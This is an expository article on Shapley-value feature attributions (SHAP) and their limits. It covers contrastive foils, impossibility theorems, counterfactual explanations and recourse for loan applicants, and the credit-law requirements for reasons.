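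To justify such choices, Watson adds a "rationality" axiom to those that define the Shapley value. It requires the chosen reference group to give scores that lead to actions with the highest expected benefit for the user. He argues that only his scores satisfy all the axioms. But his proof assumes that a group meeting his conditions will always produce the most useful scores, so it gives no independent reason to believe this. In practice, people may not know their preferences precisely enough to check.

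One worry is that users will keep trying reference groups until they get the scores they want. Watson replies that sometimes no cases will meet the conditions, that statistical tests can expose results based on only a few cases, and that users should disclose their choices. These safeguards would catch careless searching, but someone could still pick the most convenient of several large and reasonable groups. Disclosure would let others object to that choice.

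Another option is to compare the prediction with that for just one real case. *From Abstract to Actionable* (Xu, Chau and Burden, 2025) bases its method on that of estate agents, who value a home by comparing it with a similar one that sold recently. The paper uses sales data from King County, Washington, to explain the predicted price of a 1,360-square-foot home. The home's floor area scored −$97,000 with the interventional value function and −$316,000 with the conditional one, but readers couldn't tell from either score what size of home it was being compared with. When the home was compared with a similar one instead, having 430 fewer square feet lowered the predicted price by $27,000, and having less traffic noise raised it by $38,000. Any feature that is the same in both homes scores zero.

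Xu and colleagues also measured how much value the scores assigned to each extra square foot. This value varied less with single comparisons (standard deviation $139) than with interventional scores ($239). But the standard deviation was $135 for randomly chosen pairs of homes, so the lower variation did not come from choosing similar homes. However, the more alike two homes were, the more often features affected the price in the expected direction. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that unusual homes may have no good match.

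### A foil in the output

So far, the foil has been another input, but someone who asks why a model labelled a photograph "cat" rather than "dog" is comparing two possible outputs for the same input. Additivity makes Shapley values easy to compute for this question, because a feature's score for the difference between the two outputs is its score for "cat" minus its score for "dog". *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) proves that, given additivity and two other conditions, subtraction is the only possible method for the related task of explaining why one argument is stronger than another in a network of arguments that support or attack each other.

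The scores still depend on an average after subtraction. They add up to the gap between "cat" and "dog" for this photograph minus the average gap across the reference distribution. The user has specified an output to compare against, but still has to choose reference inputs.

Pliatsika's *We need to explain our explanations* changes both in an invented example about auditions for a survival show, which end in "no", "maybe" or "yes". Contestants with a muscle score of 50 or less get "no", and those above 100 get "yes". In between, men get "maybe", but women get "maybe" only if their height score is above 50. A woman with a muscle score of 91 and a height score of 47 gets "no", and her agent wants to know why she didn't get "maybe".

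With SHAP's default settings, muscle has the highest SHAP score. Pliatsika then uses only people who got "maybe" as reference inputs, and replaces the model's output with 1 for "maybe" and 0 for anything else. Muscle now contributes nothing, and gender becomes the main reason. This agrees with the rules, since the woman's muscle score is already in the range for "maybe". Because the right answer is known, the example is good evidence that choosing a foil can correct a misleading ranking. But since Pliatsika changed the reference inputs and the output together, it doesn't show how much each change contributed.

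### Inputs that mix the two cases

Even with a single reference input, a Shapley value depends on the model's outputs for hybrids of the two cases being compared, as well as for the cases themselves. If the cases differ in two features, there are two hybrids, each taking one of those features from each case. If they differ in ten features, there are 1,022.

In the two-feature model, the hybrids between (1, 1) and (0, 0) are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Starting from (0, 0), replacing x1 alone raises the output from −1/2 to 1, which is the whole difference between the two cases. Yet x2 scores 1 and x1 only 1/2, because replacing x2 first raises the output to 3/2, which neither case has. A small change to the model makes the problem worse. Suppose the outputs for (0, 0) and (0, 1) are 0 and 2. Then x1 adds 1 if replaced first and −1 if replaced second, so it scores 0, while x2 scores 1. Replacing x1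 alone still produces the whole difference, but x2 gets all the credit. Naming a foil therefore doesn't remove the kind of failure that Huang and Marques-Silva describe.

Similarly, Kumar and colleagues argue that even if the foil is a case with the better outcome a person wants, a feature's score averages several effects, only one of which comes from changing that feature alone to match the foil.

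Some hybrids may also never occur in the data, as can happen with any interventional score. Using a reference input similar to the one being explained reduces this problem. If the two inputs differ in only one feature, there are no hybrids, and that feature's score is the difference between the two outputs. But the comparison is useful only if the user wanted to know about such a similar case.

### Who chooses the foil?

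*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that tables of data rarely have a neutral reference point, and that using zeros, means or medians can greatly change the scores. Pliatsika acknowledges that explanations would be easier to compare if everyone used the same default, but objects that this would also impose the same question on everyone. In the audition example, an organiser who reported the default scores would give muscle as the main reason for the rejection, and the contestant might not think to ask for the comparison that puts gender first.

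The same choice arises with language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes "noir" after "Le chien est". The words already written help to predict "noir", but a user who wants to know which part of the prompt led to it needs a different calculation, which points to "black". *DeltaTrace* (2026) uses a version of the prompt with some tokens masked as the foil, and divides the resulting change in the response's log-probability among those tokens.

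Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, ask why a model wrote a wrong token rather than a right one. They divide the difference between the model's scores for the two tokens among the words of the input. To do this, they pass credit backwards through the network instead of using Shapley values. In one case, a small model used a comma although the prompt forbade commas. The word "commas" in the prompt did not count against the comma in the small model, but it did in a larger one.

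Tan and colleagues had difficulty finding suitable foils. They looked for the first token at which an answer went wrong and an alternative that would put the model back on a correct path, and they required the model to have clearly preferred the wrong token. They found such a pair in only 17% to 41% of failures, depending on the benchmark. Even with a suitable pair, many errors in mathematics remained unexplained. In one, the model wrote 0 instead of 1 while working out a power of 1.0175, and Tan and colleagues suggest that explaining the mistake may require tracing the calculation through individual neurons.

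## Do Shapley values predict what happens when a feature changes?

An analyst at the bank may want to know how much the predicted probability of repayment would change if an applicant's income rose by a tenth. The analyst cannot reliably infer this from the SHAP scores. A positive score for income does not guarantee that more income would raise the probability, and changing a feature that scores zero can still change the output. Both problems occur in the two-feature model at (1, 1). Changing x1 to 0 raises the output from 1 to 3/2 even though x1 scores 0, and changing x2 has no effect even though it scores 1/4.

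The sign of a Shapley value can mislead about the effect of raising a feature, even when the model is a weighted sum. *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (2026) gives the example of a model that computes x1 − x2, at the input (1, −1). The output is 2, and if both features average zero, each has a Shapley value of 1. Raising x1 raises the output, but raising x2 lowers it, and raising both by the same amount has no effect. The Shapley value of x2 is positive because its weight is negative and its value is below average.

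In this model, someone who knows the averages can still work out what happens when x2 changes. Dividing x2's score, 1, by the difference between x2 and its average, −1, gives x2's weight in the model, −1. The question is whether any similar method works for more complicated models.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that for many kinds of model there is no reliable way. Their result covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the prediction minus the average output over the reference distribution, as Shapley's efficiency axiom requires. Linearity concerns models that add up separate functions, one for each feature. A method is linear if each feature's score in such a model is the score that its own function would get alone. Together,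 the two properties leave only one possible score for each feature of an additive model:

score of feature j = f_j(x_j) − average of f_j

SHAP has both properties if it uses the interventional value function. So does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks. It averages the output's rate of change with respect to each feature along a straight line from a baseline input to the explained input, then multiplies that average by the feature's change in value between the two inputs. For a function of one feature, the result is the change in the function's output. The conditional value function can give credit to a feature the model ignores, so it breaks the linearity condition when features are correlated. Bilodeau and colleagues do not settle whether their result applies to that version of SHAP.

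They treat the user of an explanation as someone running a hypothesis test. The user sees the scores and chooses between two claims about how the model behaves near the input, such as "raising this feature raises the output" and "raising this feature lowers the output". The test's sensitivity is the probability of choosing the first claim when it is true, and its specificity is the probability of choosing the second when it is true. They calculate both for the model on which the test does worst.

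Someone who ignores the scores and picks the first claim with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p, which add up to 1. The theorem shows that no test based on the scores can do better:

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

This holds under two conditions. First, the class of possible models must be rich enough that a model can behave in either of the two ways near the input and still take freely chosen values further away. Neural networks easily meet this condition. Second, the reference distribution must include some inputs outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about.

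### Why the scores can't settle it

The proof keeps the model's behaviour near the input fixed and changes its outputs elsewhere to give the score any desired value. For example, suppose a model has a single feature, the input is 2, the only reference input is 0, and the output follows straight lines between the values in this table.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Output at 2 | Output at 3 | Score at 2 |
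|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −3 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −3 |

With one feature, the score is the output at 2 minus the output at 0. Near the input, the output rises in models A and C and falls in B and D. But A and B have the same prediction and the same score, and C and D also match each other on both. A user who sees a score of 1 must therefore treat A and B alike. If the user answers "rises" with probability p and "falls" otherwise, the answer is right with probability p for A and 1 − p for B, so the two probabilities always add up to 1.

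Adding more features doesn't help. If we add the same function of the other features to both A and B, linearity guarantees that the two models still have the same scores. The argument also works for other claims about the model's behaviour near the input, such as the claim that the output doesn't respond to the feature at all, because a model can be flat near the input and still take the same values farther away.

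The theorem makes precise a point that Bordt and von Luxburg had made specifically about Shapley values. The scores are unrelated to the model's gradient (its rate of change at the input) and don't approximate the model near that input, although many people believe otherwise. They are "local" only in the sense that they are about one prediction.

### From the worst case to typical models

One objection is that this is a worst-case result. Models like B and C may be rare in practice, and a rule that fails on a few unusual models could still be useful.

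But the score can have the wrong sign even for simple models, such as those that compute ax^n − x, where a is random and n is at least 2. For the input 1 and the baseline 0, the score is a − 1 and the model's slope at the input is na − 1, so the signs disagree whenever a lies between 1/n and 1. If a is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, this happens with probability (1 − 1/n)/2, which is 1/4 for a quadratic (n = 2) and approaches 1/2 as n grows. The probability depends on how a is distributed. If a were almost always above 1, the sign would almost always be right.

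In experiments from around 2022, Bilodeau and colleagues also compared SHAP and Integrated Gradients with three methods that the theorem doesn't cover, because their scores need not add up to the gap between the prediction and the average prediction. The three methods were raw gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients at many slightly altered copies of the input) and LIME (which fits a simple model to the outputs around the input). One task, which they call recourse, was to tell whether changing a feature would move the output in the desired direction. Another was to tell whether the model was using a spurious feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were often little better than guessing, although the results differed between tabular data and images.

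The recourse test used only the sign and size of each score, so it shows that one simple way of reading SHAP fails. A user who also checked whether the feature's value was above or below average would have avoided the mistake in the x1 − x2 example. The theorem rules out a reading that works for every model in a rich class, but it doesn't show how much a more careful reading could have helped in these experiments.

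Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared SHAP scores with the effects of directly changing features inside a language model, GPT-2 Small. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that redescribes a network's internal activity as thousands of separate features. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to tell from these features whether a film review was positive, and calculated SHAP scores for the probe. Then they increased each of 116 features in turn and measured how much the language model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

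Features with larger average scores tended to have larger effects, but the relationship was weak. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.26 for a linear probe and 0.28 for a small neural network. The average scores didn't predict the direction of the effects at all. This is expected for the linear probe, because each score is a weight times the feature's distance from its mean, and over many sentences those distances roughly cancel, whatever the weight is. The weights had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effects.

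Scores for single sentences predicted direction better than averaged scores did, but still poorly. Among the features active in a sentence, the correlation was 0.14 for the linear probe, against −0.31 for the averages. Xie and Al-Moubayed also found that SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method agreed with one another much more than with the measured effects, so agreement between methods is not good evidence that any of them predicts the result of a change. Some of the mismatch may arise because the scores described the probe, while the interventions changed the language model.

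In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could use SHAP scores to make this kind of prediction. They changed the three highest-scoring features of a model that forecasts a household's electricity use, and asked two language models whether the forecast would rise, fall or stay about the same. Given the SHAP scores, the language models were right 53% of the time. Random answers would be right a third of the time, and always answering "rise" would be right 47% of the time, because the forecast rose in 28 of the 60 cases. Since every condition included SHAP scores, the experiment can't show whether the scores helped.

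### Do simple models escape?

For a weighted sum, a user can recover a feature's weight from one score if they know the feature's average and its value is not exactly average. One score is not enough for additive models with curves, because models A to D are all additive. But the difference between a feature's scores at two of its values is exactly the change in output from moving between them, because the average of f_j cancels in the subtraction.

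Interactions break this rule. In the two-feature model, moving from (1, 1) to (0, 1) changes only x1:

| Input | Output | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| (0, 1) | 3/2 | 0 | 3/4 |

The output rises by 1/2, but the score of x1 stays at 0. The whole increase appears in the score of x2, even though x2 hasn't changed. The changes in all the scores do add up to the change in the output, because the scores always sum to the output minus a fixed average. But computing the new scores requires running the model on the new input, which already gives the new output.

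How simple does a model have to be before an explanation reveals something about it? Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, give a general way to ask this. They begin with a set of models that the user considers possible, such as all decision trees up to some depth. The prediction rules out every model that gives a different output for the input, and the explanation may rule out more. An explanation is informative if:

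R(models that match the prediction and the explanation) < R(models that match the prediction)

Here R is the Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of how flexible a set of models is. It measures how closely, on average, the best model in the set can match labels of +1 or −1 assigned by coin toss to randomly drawn inputs. The definition excludes empty explanations, such as one that merely repeats the prediction, which is faithful to the model but rules out nothing.

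Günther and colleagues prove that interventional SHAP is never informative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth and the features are continuous. The scores depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with the explained input. Randomly drawn inputs almost never share such a value, so a deep enough tree can fit any labels on them without changing the scores, by putting each input in its own tiny region.

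The same is true of additive models whose curves are deep decision trees, even though SHAP recovers those curves exactly. If a curve can jump anywhere between the points we know, those points tell us nothing about the rest of it. Günther and colleagues add that if each explanation is uninformative, collecting more of them doesn't help. So in an additive model, we can use a feature's SHAP scores at two values to find the exact effect of moving between them, but to say anything about a third value, we need some limit on how fast the curve can change.

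SHAP becomes informative when the trees have limited depth. Subtracting the sum of the scores from the prediction gives the model's average output, and a shallow tree has too few regions to fit every set of labels and also have the required average. The proof uses only this average, a single number that the bank could publish once for all applicants. An explanation can therefore be informative in this sense without helping the analyst predict the effect of a higher income.

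The negative results are also limited because they rely on Rademacher complexity, which depends on the best-fitting model in the set, however strange that model is. Someone with good reason to think smooth models are more likely than jagged ones might still learn from a score. Günther and colleagues say the next step is to measure how much information an explanation gives, not just whether it gives any.

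Other methods are also informative only under certain conditions. A gradient is uninformative if the model can be any differentiable function, because the slope at one point may come from a tiny ripple. It becomes informative if there are limits on how steep the model can be and how quickly the slope can change. A rule that guarantees the same classification throughout a region is informative even for trees of any depth, as long as the region contains some share of the population. Such a rule is like an AXp with ranges in place of exact values. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers who provide explanations should add guarantees about the surrounding region or disclose limits on the model's complexity. They doubt that current methods without such guarantees or disclosures are suitable for the explanations that Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act requires.

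*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a separate limit on using feature rankings to predict what other versions of a model will do. If two features carry almost the same information, equally accurate models may rely on different ones. A faithful ranking then has to change from model to model, so a single ranking for all of them must either be wrong about some models or leave the two features unranked. This limit applies to any method of ranking features, including SHAP.

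### Asking the model directly

Defenders of Shapley values can accept all these theorems and reply that the scores were never meant to predict local changes. The scores compare a prediction with an average, and the gap between the two is the same for models A and B. Günther and colleagues consider a similar objection, that a local explanation should give the reasons for one decision rather than reveal the rest of the function. They answer that methods such as SHAP compute their explanations by running the model on other inputs, so the explanations are partly about those inputs. This is a good reason to study what the scores reveal about the model, but a comparison with the average still doesn't predict the model's output at nearby inputs. The defenders' reply therefore succeeds, but it leaves the analyst's question unanswered.

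*On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (2021) proposes Neighbourhood SHAP, which makes Shapley values more local by drawing the reference inputs from around the explained input. It still satisfies the Shapley axioms. If every reference input is nearby, the construction behind the impossibility theorem no longer works, because distant outputs don't affect the scores. But if the neighbourhood is symmetric around the input and the output rises at a constant rate across it, the reference outputs average to the prediction itself, so the score is zero however steep the rise.

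If an analyst wants to know how a prediction would change if the applicant's income rose by a tenth, the right reference input is the applicant's own record with that higher income. Only income differs between the two records, so income's Shapley value is the difference between their predictions. This answers the analyst's question, but the analyst could get the same answer without the Shapley formula by running the model on both records and subtracting.

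Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this direct approach, in which the analyst states exactly what they want to know and runs the model on inputs chosen to answer it. For example, to check whether raising income by up to a tenth ever lowers the probability of repayment, the analyst could try a random sample of incomes in that range. If the probability is below its current level for at least a tenth of the range, the chance that 30 random tries all miss those incomes is at most 0.9^30, or about 4%. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a theorem about what such queries can achieve, and point out that running the model repeatedly can do better than many complicated attribution methods.

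Computation is rarely an obstacle to testing changes in one feature, because estimating SHAP scores already requires running the model many times. Testing joint changes to many features takes far more runs. The analyst also has to decide what happens to the other features. A rise in income may come with a longer working week or a new job. If the analyst leaves working hours and job unchanged, the result shows how the model responds to an edited record, not what would happen to a real applicant who earned more.

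An applicant who receives only a list of scores can't run these tests. The theorem matters most to such applicants, because they can't tell whether the bank's model is more like A or B unless the bank runs the altered record for them.

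## Do Shapley values tell people how to get a different decision?

A rejected loan applicant may care less about the reasons than about what would get a loan approved next year. A counterfactual explanation addresses this more directly than SHAP scores do, because it describes a changed input that would have received a different output. With SHAP scores, the applicant has to guess what to change, and would naturally pick the features with the most negative scores.

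*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed giving people counterfactual explanations of automated decisions. In its example, a bank turns down a loan applicant who earns £30,000 a year and adds that it would have offered the loan if the applicant had earned £45,000. The applicant can use this explanation without understanding the model, and the bank doesn't have to disclose how the model works.

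### How to find a counterfactual

Wachter and colleagues search for an input x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input and y′ is the desired output. The first term grows as the output for x′ gets further from y′, and the second grows as x′ gets further from x. A program solves the problem repeatedly, raising λ until the output is close enough to y′. It also starts from several random points, which can lead to different counterfactuals.

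The result depends on how one measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest:

d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

MAD_k is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which is the median distance of its values from their median. Dividing by it makes a change count less if the feature varies widely in the data. Summing absolute rather than squared differences tends to produce counterfactuals that change only a few features, which makes the advice easier to follow.

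They show how much the choice of distance matters with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and law school entrance exam score. They asked what changes would give each student an average prediction. For one Black student with a GPA of 3.3 and an exam score of 28, the plain sum of squared differences changed the race to white, the exam score to 28.9 and the GPA to 5.3, which is above the usual maximum of 4. The weighted distance left the GPA unchanged, but changed the race to white and the exam score to 33.5.

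The student can't act on the part about race, but it shows that the prediction depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that the prediction was independent of race, because it reveals only some of the features the prediction depends on.

For advice, the search has to exclude changes that a person can't make. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering features within their control. They look for the cheapest action a that solves this problem:

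minimise cost(a), subject to f(x + a) = approval and a ∈ A(x)

The set A(x) contains the actions open to this person, so it excludes impossible changes such as becoming younger, giving up a doctorate or holding half a credit card. Ustun and colleagues measure an action's difficulty by how far it moves the person through the percentiles of the population. For linear classifiers, standard optimisation software either finds the easiest action that would change the decision or proves that none exists, and it took less than a tenth of a second in their experiments. They suggest giving people a list of alternatives, which they call a flipset. In their invented example, an applicant could go from five credit cards to three, reduce a debt of $3,250 to $1,000, or open both a savings and a retirement account.

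Proving that no action exists is as important as giving advice, because some models leave people with no way to get approved. SHAP scores can't reveal this. Suppose a model approves only applicants with x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, all four combinations of values are equally likely, and people can change x2 but not x1. For an applicant at (0, 0), each feature scores −1/8. Changing x2 would not get this applicant approved, because x1 would still be 0, even though the negative score for x2 looks like a reason to change it.

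### Where the scores give bad advice

Kumar and colleagues show the problem with a model that has one feature:

f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)²

If x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the average output is 0. Someone with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so the Shapley value of x is +2. This is the highest output the model can give, and any change to x lowers it. But because the Shapley value is positive and x is above average, the person might conclude that raising x further would raise the output.

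The score also doesn't indicate which way to change x. Two other people, one at x = 0 and one at x = 2, both have an output of 1 and a score of +1, but the first should raise x and the second should lower it.

In the two-feature model, someone at (1, 1) who wants an output above 1 has to change x1, which scores 0, and leave x2 alone. If they started with x2, which scores higher, the output would not change. If they then changed x1 as well, they would end up at (0, 0), where the model gives its lowest output.

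### Drawing the reference inputs from counterfactuals

These scores compare the input with an average that nobody is trying to reach. Choosing a better reference input can help. In the two-feature model, only (0, 1) gives an output above 1. Using it as the reference assigns the whole difference in output to x1, which is the feature to change.

Albini, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, turn this idea into a method called Counterfactual SHAP. For a rejected applicant, they find the 100 most similar people in the training data whom the model would accept, and compute interventional Shapley values with these people as the reference inputs. A Shapley value doesn't show whether to raise or lower a feature, so they add a direction. If the accepted people have a higher average income than the applicant, for example, the advice is to raise income.

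Albini and colleagues tested the method with "counterfactual-ability", a measure of how useful a set of scores is to someone who wants a different decision. It assumes that a person changes only the few features that count most against them, moves each in the suggested direction, and divides the effort among them in fixed proportions. In the main tests these proportions are random, to represent people's different circumstances. Counterfactual-ability is higher when the person has to move a shorter total distance, in percentiles, before the decision changes.

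They trained boosted trees on data about home equity credit, Lending Club loans and wine quality, then explained up to 4,000 rejections from each dataset. The strongest alternative was ordinary SHAP with reference inputs drawn from all the cases the model would accept, whether or not they resembled the rejected one. The table shows the percentage of cases in which Counterfactual SHAP led to a smaller change than this alternative, minus the percentage in which it led to a larger one.

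| Features changed | Home equity credit | Lending Club | Wine quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −7.8 | 7.9 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 1.6 | 15.3 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 9.8 | 12.0 |
| 5 | 6.4 | 17.1 | 9.7 |

Counterfactual SHAP did better in most of these tests, but not when a borrower could change only the top feature. The number of reference inputs also mattered. With only the nearest accepted case, the result for home equity credit with five features fell to −31.7. With 1,000 cases, the result for wine with five features fell to −37.0.

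Some of Counterfactual SHAP's advantage may have come from its directions rather than its scores. It calculated directions for each applicant separately, while the other methods used one direction per feature for everybody, based on correlations in the training data. The experiment involved no real applicants, so the results hold only if people respond to scores as Albini and colleagues assume.

A bank that uses this method has already found 100 accepted cases that it could show the applicant. Albini and colleagues turn these cases into scores because they think one counterfactual leaves the applicant no choice, while a long list is hard to take in. But the scores leave out how far each feature has to move, which the applicant needs to know.

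### Are the highest-scoring features necessary or sufficient?

Counterfactuals can also serve as a test of ordinary SHAP scores. Mothilal, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, use them to define two measures. To find a feature's necessity, they ask a program for counterfactuals that change only that feature, and record the share of its attempts that succeed. To find its sufficiency, they hold the feature fixed and let everything else change:

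sufficiency = success rate when all features can change − success rate when this feature can't

If a value is enough to secure the prediction, the search should fail whenever that value stays in place, so sufficiency should be high.

They applied both measures to the three features that SHAP and LIME ranked highest for 200 people in each of three datasets. In German Credit, which has 20 features, none of the top three had a necessity above 50%, and many were below 30%. Changing the remaining features together almost always produced a counterfactual. Sufficiency was close to zero in both German Credit and the Adult income data. In the Lending Club data, the top feature was usually the loan grade, the company's own rating of how likely a borrower is to repay. Changing it alone often changed the prediction, but its sufficiency was below 20% with their main search method.

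Part of the result comes from the design of the test. In German Credit, one feature is compared with 17 others that can all change at once. The researchers also asked for up to eight different counterfactuals per person, and changing a feature with only two possible values can produce at most one. Within the top three, necessity mostly followed the ranking, so a higher score was some indication that changing the feature would matter. But changing all three together didn't always produce a counterfactual, so an applicant can't rely on changing the top-ranked features to get approved. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) also reports that many common explanation methods fail to identify necessary or sufficient features reliably.

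Mothilal and colleagues then reversed the procedure and derived scores from counterfactuals. A feature's score is the share of a person's counterfactuals in which it changes. With one search method, the top two features in German Credit were the number of existing credits at the bank and the number of dependants, which LIME had ranked 13th and 18th. The methods disagreed more on a model with more than 200 features that predicts whether a hospital will admit a patient. The counterfactual scores ranked triage measurements first, LIME ranked the patient's main complaint first, and SHAP ranked demographic features first.

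### When do the scores and counterfactuals agree?

*On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (Albini, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives conditions under which Shapley values equal scores that count changes in this way.

They begin with Counterfactual SHAP and replace the model's numerical output with its decision, coded as 1 for the original decision and 0 for the other. They also adjust the counting so that one unit of credit per counterfactual is divided equally among the features it changes. The last condition, maximal sparsity, is that restoring any of the changed features to their original values must bring back the original decision.

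A counterfactual that changes three features shows why the two scores are then equal. The Shapley calculation starts from the counterfactual and restores the original values in random order. By maximal sparsity, restoring the first feature brings back the original decision, and restoring the other two adds nothing. Each feature is first in a third of the orders, so each scores 1/3, the same as its share of the counterfactual's credit. Averaging over several counterfactuals keeps the two scores equal.

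Without maximal sparsity, they can differ greatly. In Albini and colleagues' example, six features all equal 1, and the decision is positive if x1 is 1 and either x2 is 1 or x3 and x4 are both 1. The counterfactual sets the first five features to 0.

| Score | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | x5 | x6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 7/12 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal share of the changes | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 0 |

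The model does not use x5, so x5 correctly gets a Shapley value of zero, while counting changes gives it as much credit as x1. This is a point in favour of Shapley values, because they can show which changes in a counterfactual affect the prediction and which are unnecessary.

The maximally sparse counterfactuals in this example change x1 alone, both x2 and x3, or both x2 and x4. Albini and colleagues list {x1, x2} and {x1, x3, x4}, which are actually the sets of features whose values guarantee the original decision. If both x1 and x2 are 0, restoring x2 doesn't bring that decision back. When features are 0 or 1, the changes in a maximally sparse counterfactual are exactly a CXp.

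Removing superfluous changes had a large effect on the scores in three real datasets. The rank correlation between scores from the original and the sparse counterfactuals was between 0.43 and 0.84 for the Shapley methods, and between 0.03 and 0.77 for the counting methods. So we can't assume that the conditions for agreement hold. Agreement also makes the scores less informative, because for each counterfactual they then show only which features changed. The applicant still needs the counterfactual itself to learn what values to aim for.

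### Useful advice can't always be stable

People often want explanations to be stable, so that nearly identical applicants get nearly identical advice. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that this can conflict with giving recourse. Their theorem covers every method that gives each feature one number, including counterfactuals if we treat the change in each feature as its score. The impossibility theorem about a model's behaviour near an input doesn't cover all of these methods.

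The theorem assumes that a person can move only a limited distance from their current input and wants some improvement in the output. A method is "recourse sensitive" if its scores, read as a direction of movement, point towards an improvement the person can reach whenever there is one. A method is robust if its scores vary continuously with the input. The theorem applies to any goal that depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change, and that a person can reach from some starting points but never without moving. For each such goal, there is a continuous model for which no method is both recourse sensitive and robust.

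Even a model that returns x² shows the conflict. Suppose each person can change x by at most 1 and wants to raise the output by at least 1/2.

- If x is below −1/4, only moving left works, so the score must be negative.
- If x is above 1/4, only moving right works, so the score must be positive.
- If x is between −1/4 and 1/4, either direction works, so the score can have either sign but can't be zero.

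A score that varies continuously from negative to positive must equal zero somewhere between −1/4 and 1/4. At that point it does not indicate which direction to move, although the person could succeed by moving either way.

Because counterfactuals tell people how to get a different decision, their advice can't always change continuously with the input. If a model rejects everyone inside a circle, the shortest way out is to the left for someone just left of the centre and to the right for someone just right of it, so two nearly identical people can get opposite advice. This doesn't happen if the accepted inputs form a convex region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), because each rejected person then has a single nearest accepted input. Linear classifiers have convex accepted regions, but adding a squared feature can be enough to make the region non-convex.

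Fokkema and colleagues think recourse should take priority over robustness when the two conflict. That seems right for an individual applicant, who loses little by receiving one of two equally good suggestions. They also propose giving people all the directions that work, rather than just one. This makes robustness easier to achieve, but the explanation is then no longer a list with one score per feature.

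### The case against counterfactuals

A rejected applicant usually has many possible counterfactuals, and the nearest may not be the most useful. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes several types by whether the changes are necessary or sufficient for a different output and whether the explanation covers one input or the whole model. Nearly all existing programs produce the same type, which gives sufficient changes for a single input.

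Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that choosing among counterfactuals requires facts that neither the model nor its training data contain. Suppose a lender considers income and length of employment, and tells an applicant to earn $5,000 more. If the applicant moves to a better-paid job, their length of employment goes back to zero, and the lender may refuse them again. If they wait for a raise in their current job, both features improve, so a smaller raise may be enough. The counterfactual matches neither course of action, because it changes income and holds everything else fixed.

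Distance has a similar weakness. One lender's data might make $5,000 of income equivalent to a year in a job, while another's might make it $10,000. Neither figure reflects how hard each change would be for a particular applicant. For example, someone who needs a job with better health insurance won't stay in the old one just to lengthen their employment record.

The advice can also fail if the lender retrains the model before the applicant has finished making the changes. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggested that lenders should honour a counterfactual as a promise. Another problem arises if the model favours people who have spent two to four years in their job over those who have stayed longer, because an applicant who overshoots the target may be refused again. Lenders also set the interest rate, so an applicant who follows the advice may qualify only for an expensive loan, and a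 lender could choose the advice to suit its own profit.

Advice about the easiest change can also hide the main reason for a decision. If a model relies heavily on race, a counterfactual that mentions only income may lead the applicant to think the outcome was within their control. Barocas and colleagues point out that someone deciding whether to contest a refusal may most need to know about the features they can't change.

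Wachter and colleagues anticipated the objection about causes. They replied that accurate causal models are difficult to build, and that counterfactuals have uses that don't need them, such as helping people check whether the lender holds incorrect data about them. This is a good defence of counterfactuals as descriptions of the model, but it doesn't make them reliable advice. These objections don't favour Shapley values as advice either, because the scores contain no information about causes or how hard a change would be to make, and they don't identify a change that would alter the model's decision.

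Applicants could apply what they know about their own lives if they saw several counterfactuals or could try out changes themselves. Barocas and colleagues warn that lenders may resist this, because enough such answers would reveal the whole model.

### What the law requires

US credit law requires something closer to SHAP scores than to counterfactuals. When Barocas and colleagues reviewed the rules in 2019, lenders had to give rejected applicants the specific, principal reasons for the decision, usually no more than four. They didn't have to explain how a factor had counted against the applicant, so a lender could write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short.

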